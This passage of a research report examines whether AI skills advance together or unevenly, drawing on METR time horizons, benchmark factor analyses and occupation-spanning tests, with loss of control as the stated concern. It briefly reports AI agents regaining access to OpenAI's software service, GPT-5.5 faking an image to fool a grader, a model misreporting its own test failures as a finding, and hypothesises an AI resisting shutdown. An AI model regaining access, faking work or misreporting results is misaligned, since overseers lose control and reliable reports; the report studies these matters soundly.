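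In games, gaps between domains have lasted about two decades. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that applies time horizons to chess. It suggests that chess programs already had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, though it depends on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, computers became superhuman at chess in 1997, but at Go only in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. Programmers built each of those systems for a single game, so this history is weak evidence about language models.

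### METR's study of nine benchmarks

METR's July 2025 study is the main attempt to compare time horizons across domains. METR chose nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and find public scores for many leading models, and it ran almost no new tests. It then fitted the same logistic curve it uses for software, adjusting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

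For some benchmarks, METR had results on individual tasks or separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, so it could estimate both the horizon and β, the steepness of the curve relating success to task length. If more than half the models had a β below 0.25, METR dropped the benchmark from the main analysis because task length predicted difficulty too weakly. At a β of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28.

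Other benchmarks offered only one overall score per model, which is not enough to determine two parameters. METR therefore assumed a β of 0.6, the average on its own software suite, and searched for the horizon that would produce the score. For example, Epoch AI gives a median human time of about 112 seconds for OSWorld, a test of simple desktop computer tasks. People succeed on 72% of the tasks, and METR divides the time by that rate to allow for failed attempts, which gives 155 seconds. If every task took that long, an agent scoring 42.5%, the best result Epoch AI listed in 2025, would have a horizon of about 110 seconds.

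The method is much less reliable for scores far from 50%. Epoch AI expected agents to pass 85% on OSWorld by the end of 2025. At that score, the same calculation gives a horizon of 19 minutes if β is 0.6, but nearly two and a half hours if β is 0.3. A test made of two-minute tasks can show that agents' time horizon is longer than two minutes, but not how much longer. On its own suite, METR could compare the score-only method with its original estimates, and the results were within a factor of two and usually within 25%.

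| Domain | Benchmarks | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA Diamond | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla owners' driving records | Not comparable | About 20 months |

Software was therefore not an outlier among intellectual tasks. Horizons grew roughly exponentially or faster in every domain in the table, which supports the view that they rise together. But computer use was about two years behind, and self-driving was improving far more slowly.

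The cause of the lag in computer use matters to the dispute. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it sampled, often after the agent had made a sound plan. Clicking seems to be a weak skill that limits these agents, and it has little to do with staying on course. However, horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure instead of a picture of it, so bad clicking is probably not the whole explanation.

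The self-driving result warrants more caution. METR took the average distance Tesla cars travelled before the driver had to intervene, converted it to time at assumed speeds, and multiplied by 0.693 to get a half-life. The records come from surveys and tracking apps, and owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. The 20-month doubling time also covers only Tesla's system, and METR thinks Waymo, a rival that doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead.

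Many of the human times are also rough. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the study, timed himself on a sample of MATH questions, and for LiveCodeBench he used his own typical times from practising for job interviews. If these errors are similar for short and long tasks, they affect the horizons more than the growth rates.

A more serious limit is the choice of domains. METR points out that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The benchmarks also leave out persuasion, bargaining and running an organisation, which are central to the argument that breadth matters. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. METR suspects that designers also favour domains where progress is imminent. The study could therefore have found parallel growth partly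 because it had no data on domains where growth is slow.

### How long catching up would take

A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, because 2^5.6 is about 50. The time a lagging domain needs to reach the level software has today is therefore

T = D × log₂(G)

where G is the gap and D is the lagging domain's doubling time.

| Gap | Doublings | D = 4 months | D = 7 months | D = 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
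| 40-fold | 5.3 | 21 months | 3.1 years | 8.9 years |
| 50-fold | 5.6 | 23 months | 3.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 27 months | 3.9 years | 11.1 years |

The doubling time matters much more than the size of the gap. Doubling the gap from 50-fold to 100-fold adds one doubling time, which is four months in the fastest case. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to 20 adds more than seven years.

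Software's time horizon also keeps growing in the meantime. If the horizons for software and computer use both double every four months, computer use reaches software's current level after 23 months, but the 50-fold gap remains. If software's horizon doubles every four months and the other domain's every 20, the gap widens about fivefold each year. The gap closes only if the lagging domain's horizon grows faster than software's. If it doubled every two months while software's doubled every four, the two would meet after 23 months.

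Whether the delay or the gap matters more depends on the danger. Suppose a system needs a one-day horizon in bargaining before it can resist people who want to shut it down. If that threshold is fixed, the delay matters more, because further gains in software don't change when the bargaining horizon reaches one day. If opponents use AI too, the threshold rises with their tools. The gap then matters more, and a system that lags in bargaining may stay too weak for longer than the table suggests.

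In METR's data, the time horizon for computer use was 50 times shorter than the one for software in March 2025. If it doubled every four months, it would reach software's March 2025 level, about 100 minutes, in early 2027. But METR had few domains with short horizons to study, and said it didn't know whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

### WeirdML and hacking

Later measurements have mostly covered work close to software. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems, such as recognising a shape from scattered points. The benchmark's creator could not afford to pay people to attempt the problems, so he asked four language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would take to reach each of five scores on each one. He then fitted a curve like METR's.

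On WeirdML, the time horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It doubled every 4.8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.8 to 5.8. On METR's suite, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.6 hours on METR's suite and 14.5 hours on WeirdML. The WeirdML horizons for these two models are therefore three to four times as long, but the trends on the two tests differ little.

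Part of that disagreement may come from the estimated human times. Before seeing the models' answers, the creator guessed the times for three of the problems, and his guesses were lower by factors of three to eight. Adjusting for this brings the horizons close to METR's, though he thinks the match is probably a coincidence. Nobody has timed people on these problems, so the growth rate is more reliable than the horizon lengths in hours.

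WeirdML also showed differences within a single domain. GPT-5 had a shorter time horizon for reaching high scores than for reaching low ones, even after the analysis allowed for the extra time people would need. Tasks that take people equally long can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for AI. WeirdML's creator suggests that a low score may require a lot of routine code, which AI writes easily, while a high score may depend on one good idea.

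AISI's 20-hour simulated attack on a company network allows a rough comparison between hacking and software. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview had success rates of 30% and 60%. Assuming a slope of 0.6, these correspond to horizons of about 8 and 32 hours. METR's figure for an early version of the same model, around 16 hours, falls between them, so the horizon for hacking doesn't appear to be shorter than the one for software. But this is one task on an undefended network, and METR's suite already includes cybersecurity, so the comparison is only weak evidence about whether skill carries over to unrelated work.

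### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

Office work is harder to fit into this framework because it often depends on what a worker already knows. Epoch AI uses email as an example. Most emails take far less than an hour to write, and language models write fluently, but a model may lack information about what two colleagues agreed last week or whether the recipient wants the job being offered. Supplying that information might require recording much of people's working lives. A system with a long time horizon on self-contained tasks can therefore still be unable to take over a five-minute office task that depends on such information.

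AI companies' records of their own research are the best available evidence on real work, though the work is still mostly technical. In September 2026 OpenAI described using an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at researchers' requests. OpenAI grouped the requests by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's November update gives estimates for work that agents complete on their own, which can be used to calculate two rough horizons if the logistic curve applies and the typical task in each time band lies at the band's geometric midpoint.

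| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on benchmarks, while the 80% horizon took about 19 months to double. Agents became much better at long tasks that they had usually failed, but they may not have become much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they are far below the two-hour tasks that the calculation starts from.

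Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, also finds very slow growth at 80% success. He compares the companies' records with the horizons predicted from a benchmark trend. Among models that METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with roughly every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index can be used to estimate horizons METR hasn't measured. For the latest models, this method predicts horizons of about 9 hours at OpenAI and 6 hours at Google. Naam's estimates from actual use are the 16 and 9 minutes reported earlier, shorter by factors of 33 and 41.

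Progress on the index has not slowed. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If every five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon, that horizon should have doubled every 3.7 months. Either the relation between the index and the horizon does not hold for real work, or the companies' records miss much of the improvement.

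The rates could understate progress if researchers hand over harder requests as agents improve, because a four-hour task in October might then be harder than a four-hour task in March. They might instead overstate progress, since OpenAI cautions that part of the measured gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The overall figures can't show which effect is larger.

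Faulty requests are another possible explanation. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.5, this makes the 80% horizon 2.6 times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about a quarter shorter. Naam already allowed for such requests, and for faults in the agents' tools, in his OpenAI figure, so faulty requests explain the remaining gap only if he allowed too little for them.

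The human times also mean different things, because METR's are for people new to a project. With the full tenfold correction for an expert's greater speed, the benchmark estimates would be only three or four times too long, which errors in the extrapolation could explain. With a threefold correction, they would still be more than ten times too long. METR would not be surprised to find some gap. In a note, a METR author argues that companies can train on anything a program can grade, so it is very hard to build a gradable test that doesn't overstate what the models can do.

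Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its newest leading model, supports Naam's general picture. It finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research while people remain involved, but it finds no significant acceleration of the research from end to end. The nine-minute figure is Naam's reading of a Google chart that covers a single period, so it doesn't measure growth. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are better than Google's, because the two companies' staff ask their agents for different things.

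If Naam's factors are even roughly right, moving from tidy tests to real work within one domain shortens an agent's time horizon about as much as moving from software to computer use did in METR's study. A software horizon measured on benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide both to other domains and to untidy software work. The second problem matters at least as much for loss of control, because a system resisting people would have no clear specification and no program to check whether its last step had worked.

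Performance also varies widely within AI research. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs and 35% of requests to launch them, but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. If these requests were equally long, the gap between the highest and lowest rates would correspond to a 16-fold difference in horizon at a β of 0.6. The Russian article adds that agents succeeded at answering technical questions 72% of the time but at building training and test environments only 29% of the time. The broader categories in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* hide much of this variation, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A count of broad domains in which AI is competent could therefore include many tasks it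 usually fails.

### Where length stops measuring difficulty

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR found that this doesn't hold for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. If that decline continued, its success rate would fall below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. But a person can skip to the relevant scene, so answering questions about a video that long wouldn't show that the model could do 16 hours of human work.

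To test whether long irrelevant stretches were hiding an effect of video length, METR ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the result was consistent with no effect. METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning, because the question stays about the same length and the answer usually depends on a few moments.

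Price is no better as a substitute for time. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs and the prices clients paid for them. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to price, although one would expect higher-priced jobs to take longer and AI to fail at them more often. METR could not explain this, since the skills involved seem close to those in its own task suite. It recommends reporting the share of jobs completed or money earned instead of a time horizon.

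The link between task length and failure can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the time people needed to answer a question predicted failure well for GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a model gets nearly everything right, its few errors may come from faulty questions or odd gaps in its knowledge rather than from how long the questions take people.

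Nobody has established that AI systems fail more often at persuasion or bargaining tasks that take people longer. A fraudster's five-minute phone call to a suspicious bank clerk may be harder than a week of friendly letters to a lonely pensioner. To give a time horizon for such work, researchers would have to time people doing it, have AI systems attempt the same tasks, and find that the systems' failure rate rises with task length.

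## Whether AI skills rise together or separately

Measuring a time horizon requires data on how long tasks take humans, which nobody has for persuasion or bargaining. Test scores are easier to get, and researchers can use them to check whether AI models that do well on one kind of test also do well on others. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that explains much of the variation in scores across many tests. If one such factor drove all of a model's skills, the model's time horizon on software tasks would be a fair proxy for its breadth. If not, a model could be strong at coding but weak at every other skill needed to take control.

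The idea of a general factor, g, comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that in this tradition "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities somebody has. The breadth argument is about the number of abilities, so a general factor may be less relevant to it than one would expect.

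### How to extract a general factor

The usual method is principal component analysis. Suppose four models take three tests and get these invented scores out of 100.

| Model | Code | Maths | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 6 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 8 |

The analyst first rescales each test so that its scores have an average of zero and the same spread as the others. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from model to model:

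maximise Var(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃), where w₁² + w₂² + w₃² = 1

The z's are the rescaled scores and the w's are the weights. The sum is the first principal component. In this table its weights are 0.61 for code, 0.50 for maths and 0.61 for bargaining, and it accounts for 83% of the variance. Because all the weights are positive, a model with a high value tends to be better at all three skills, and an analyst would probably call the component general capability. A second component accounts for the other 17%. It separates A and C, which are better at maths than their other scores would suggest, from B and D.

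In this example, bargaining correlates perfectly with code, yet every model is terrible at it. The analysis can't show this because it first rescales the scores, which removes their absolute levels. A strong general factor is therefore evidence that the better of two models at code is probably also better at bargaining, but not that either can bargain. If the weakest skill determines success, as in a weakest-link model, D would still fail.

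Raw scores also can't show whether D is worse at bargaining than at code, since 8 out of 100 might be excellent on a test that most people do badly on. That requires comparing each score with how well people do on the same test.

### What the analyses find

Epoch AI now builds its Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. A single number can summarize them well because they largely rank models in the same order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined an earlier version of the index, with 39 benchmarks, and found that a model's index score predicted its scores on the individual benchmarks well.

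The same article applies principal component analysis to models with at least eight scores on benchmarks created since 2023. It fills in missing scores using scores from the five most similar models. The first component accounts for about half the variance. All its weights are positive, and the largest are close together, at 0.30 for a set of difficult science questions and 0.23 for repairs to real software.

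Epoch AI tested whether the other components were real by comparing them with components extracted from random numbers in a table of the same shape. The second was borderline and the rest looked like noise. Models with high values on the second component were relatively good at simulated office work, using a computer and a factory-building game, but relatively poor at questions about videos and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The effect is small, but it roughly separates carrying out many steps from solving hard problems, a distinction that matters for time horizons.

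Simple correlations give a similar result. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But some pairs may have had as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests produce a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time, so the median is much more trustworthy than the figure for any one pair.

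Earlier studies disagreed about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog*, which discusses a method of evaluating AI, cites two from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found one. The blog attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests, which must cover most of the relevant abilities for the factors to be meaningful. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and AI may need a different one.

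The same objection applies to newer analyses because, as Naam points out, benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark. A factor extracted from benchmark scores may be general across such tasks but provide little evidence of the ability to run a campaign or calm an angry supplier.

### Why scores move together

Two skills can rise together without having anything in common. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates will tend to correlate, because a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost anything. The standard formula for removing the effect of a third variable shows how much this could matter:

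r(xy, date held fixed) = (r_xy − r_x r_y) / √((1 − r_x²)(1 − r_y²))

Here r_xy is the correlation between two tests, and r_x and r_y are their correlations with release date. If both tests correlated with release date at 0.85, the formula would reduce an observed correlation of 0.73 to about 0.03. The 0.85 is hypothetical, and the formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but the example shows that Epoch AI's median need not reflect any link between skills among models of the same age.

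Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the shared dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want models that do many things and developers pay to improve each ability. AlphaGo looked like evidence for a contingent world because it could only play Go. Early large language models looked like evidence for a deep one, because training them to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

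The article slightly favours the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on making Claude good at coding and acting as an agent, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers are also spending heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if every skill improved along with the others. But the author admits that developers might do this even if training carries over well between tasks.

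Someone who uses a software horizon as a warning sign may not need to know which explanation is right, as long as companies keep paying to improve every skill. But if skills rise together only because of that spending, the warning sign would become unreliable if a company specialised, or if a dangerous skill was one that nobody could train. Customers don't pay for skill at evading investigators, for example, but the planning, persuasive writing and legal knowledge it draws on might improve anyway because customers pay for those.

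The reason AI skills rise together matters more to people trying to build safer systems. If the link between skills is contingent, developers could leave out some dangerous skills and still sell a good programming model. But if the link is deep, a model that was better at programming would also be better at manipulation, whether or not its developers wanted that.

Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations by giving models an unusual benchmark they haven't seen in training and checking whether their scores follow the shared dimension. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

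### Training on work that a program can check

The best reason to expect skills to rise separately is the way companies now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the successful ones. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly. A program can test thousands of pieces of code overnight and is rarely wrong about whether they work, while grading business plans is slower, more expensive and more prone to error.

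Suppose a grader gives good attempts a score of 1 and bad ones 0, but makes the wrong call with probability e. The average difference in reward between a good attempt and a bad one is then

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

With an error rate of 1%, the difference is 0.98. With 35%, it is 0.30, so the model gets a much weaker signal from each attempt. More attempts can average out random mistakes, but not consistent ones. For example, if graders always prefer confident prose, the model learns to write that way.

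OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra may show the effect of this. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. It seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user meant something else. These are the impressions of a blogger, thezvi, though he reports that most other feedback was negative too.

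Benchmark trends fit the same explanation. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately targeted these fields, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found no clear acceleration on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems that models tackle without external tools, a setup recent training has not focused on. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Companies might also have focused on code because customers pay well for it, in which case ease of checking would be only part of the cause.

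Good habits that a model learns through reinforcement learning on code may carry over to other work, so other skills don't have to fall behind. Companies can also use people or other models to grade work that a program can't. The argument explains why some skills are ahead today better than it supports the prediction that they will stay ahead.

### METR's tests of judgment

METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues tests AI on work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

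Newsroom America reports, however, that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two verdicts on evaluation design are compatible if METR's bar is somewhat lower than the standard a design must meet for its staff to want to use it.

These results are evidence of a lag in judgment, but weak evidence about how fast it is shrinking. Two verbal ratings a year apart don't give a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR's staff also have high standards, so a fair comparison would require knowing how often they find a use for evaluations that other people design in the same amount of time. Both tests involve written work close to AI research, so a model's results may not predict how well it would judge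 a negotiating partner.

METR had already tested conceptual reasoning in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) used five tasks, including a limited version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a dataset of rated conceptual arguments called LMCA. Existing ratings let evaluators score a model's judgment automatically, but developers could also train their models on similar ratings, which would make a good score less informative.

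### A profile of ten abilities

A general factor compares models with one another, whereas an ability profile compares one model with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence with a general factor at the top, then broad abilities, then dozens of narrow ones. The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

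| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but three of the ten abilities didn't improve at all. Mathematics, reasoning and auditory processing account for 19 of the 30 points gained. The GPT-5 scores are more than a year old and shouldn't be taken to describe today's best models, but they are a clear example of overall capability rising while some abilities stayed the same.

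Critics of the test object mainly to its total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an ordinary average lets excellence in one ability hide a complete lack of another. Multiplying the ten scores instead, as in the O-ring rule, would give both models zero. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) describes a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories. Its speed adds nine points to its total, although it is doubtful that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. He adds that many models compensate for being unable to store memories by holding large amounts of text in their context windows or looking things up in outside records.

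Such workarounds may be enough for loss of control. The agents that regained access to OpenAI's software service in July 2026 relied on material left by earlier agents, not on their own long-term memory. So a zero in the profile doesn't necessarily rule out loss of control.

The profile also leaves out several things that matter for loss of control. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that it excludes autonomous agency, so a model could do well without being able to pursue a goal unprompted. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the test also omits six physical or sensory abilities that are on a longer list psychologists use. It measures ten abilities that underlie competence instead of competence in domains such as finance or hacking, so someone could have all ten without ever having run a business.

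### Whether the gaps are closing

People who disagree about whether AI's skills are evening out often define a gap differently. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 points to 3.1, so the profile became slightly more uneven in absolute terms. But the average score rose from 2.7 to 5.7, so the profile became more even relative to the average, with the standard deviation falling from about 100% of the average to 55%.

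Tests with a maximum score create another problem. Suppose the odds of success at software are always 19 times the odds of success at bargaining:

| Stage | Software | Bargaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| Middle | 90% | 32% | 58 points |
| Late | 99% | 84% | 15 points |

The gap between the skills seems to widen and then nearly close, even though the odds ratio never changes. Skills may seem to converge near the top of a test only because scores cannot exceed the maximum.

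The most interesting recent evidence that gaps are closing comes from robotics. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained on. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it reportedly outperformed most AI systems built specifically for robots. If that holds up, a general model has beaten most specialized systems at something far from code, as one would expect in a deep world. But the claim about training is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check how much related material its training data included.

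Sceptics put more weight on what AI does outside tests. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania replies to a critic who cited rapid exponential growth in METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index as grounds for expecting very short timelines. Hanania prefers market indicators and cites Naam's comparison of benchmark forecasts with real work. But that comparison covers only research inside AI companies, so it can't show whether AI's bargaining or purchasing skills are catching up with its software skills. OpenAI itself describes the help its researchers get from agents as jagged.

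The ability to understand what a user wants may even have declined in Astra 6.2. Thezvi thought developers had largely solved the problem of models misunderstanding users before then, and was surprised to see it return in a model he considers highly intelligent. One reviewer's experience isn't enough to establish a decline, but a decline would be compatible with a general factor. A general factor describes how skills usually move together across many models, and an individual model can still gain one skill while losing another.

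## Tests that span many occupations

The most direct way to measure breadth is to give an agent work tasks from many occupations and see how much of its work is good enough. An occupation-spanning suite is a test made of such tasks. It requires finished work, such as a legal memo or a floor plan, which the profile of ten abilities does not. Graders often compare the agent's work with a professional's.

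### Choosing the work

OpenAI's test suite GDPval covers 44 occupations whose workers earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each. To decide which occupations were digital, they had a language model classify the tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital.

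Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished work. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, starts from the freelance market instead. The researchers took the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork and removed those they couldn't test. They then paid freelancers an average of $41 for copies of projects they had already done. The final set has 240 projects, mostly from Upwork, in 23 categories that include architecture, product design and video. Most were jobs done for real clients rather than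 tasks invented for the test.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that choosing work by its share of GDP is a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, so their suite covers 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law and AI that improves itself. They deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. Each of these suites samples the work its makers consider valuable, and none of the makers chose occupations for their bearing on power.

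### Tools and grading

In these tests, an agent gets a request, files and a computer to work on. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files each task needs. APEX-Agents, a suite from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and mixes the relevant files with duplicates and files from unrelated projects. TheAgentCompany, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, simulates a small software company, where agents have to message simulated colleagues for some of the information they need.

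GDPval's graders work in the occupation being tested. They see the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. An AI system's score is usually the share of comparisons in which graders judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. Two graders agree only 71% of the time.

Graders for the Remote Labor Index know which version is the human's. Three graders judge whether the AI's version completes the project at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. Agreement is much higher, at 94%, partly because almost everything the first agents produced was clearly unacceptable. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves.

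Other suites give partial credit against a rubric, a list of things the work should contain. This can make failed work look nearly finished. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, yet Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

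Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate it. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that an AI judge matched human graders on older models but overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 more than twofold. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, which a judge could detect only by inspecting the 3D model. The AI judge still ranked the models nearly correctly, so automated scores are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether any of them can do a job.

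### What the suites have found

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three suites. The table lists them, with newer results for the Remote Labor Index.

| Suite | Size | Human time per task | Grading | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks, 44 occupations | 7 to 9 hours on average, median 4 | Blind comparison with a professional's work | 47.6% (October 2025), 74% (February 2026) |
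| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects, 23 categories | 29 hours on average, median 11.5 | Whether a client would accept it | 2.5% (October 2025), 15.8% (July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks, 3 occupations | 2 hours on average | AI judge with a rubric | 30% (February 2026) |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the first top score on GDPval, and GPT-5.2 Pro later took the lead with 60% wins and 14% ties. Some tasks have become easier because about 5% assume a date that has now passed. For example, a model asked to forecast an energy market may be able to look up what happened.

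OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal suite of longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, though this doesn't show how close either model is to a professional.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on partial credit in Agents' Last Exam, a suite of multi-step professional assignments. But Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model. The nine excluded tasks could in principle move Fable's average by seven points, so Astra's lead is less certain than it looks.

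The Remote Labor Index shows the largest relative gain. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, about six times the best rate when the index was released. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that graders could assess before the US government restricted access to the model.

More time and better tools probably account for part of the gain. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run. The new scores are better estimates of what AI can do, but the rise since 2025 overstates how much the models themselves improved.

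The best model scored 12% on GDPx in early November 2026. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken a substantial lead, with most of its gains in scientific fields. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models and four others all fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. This is partly because of how Epoch AI maintains its test. It had earlier removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and it now partly automates that step in its own work.

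### Why two tests disagreed in October 2025

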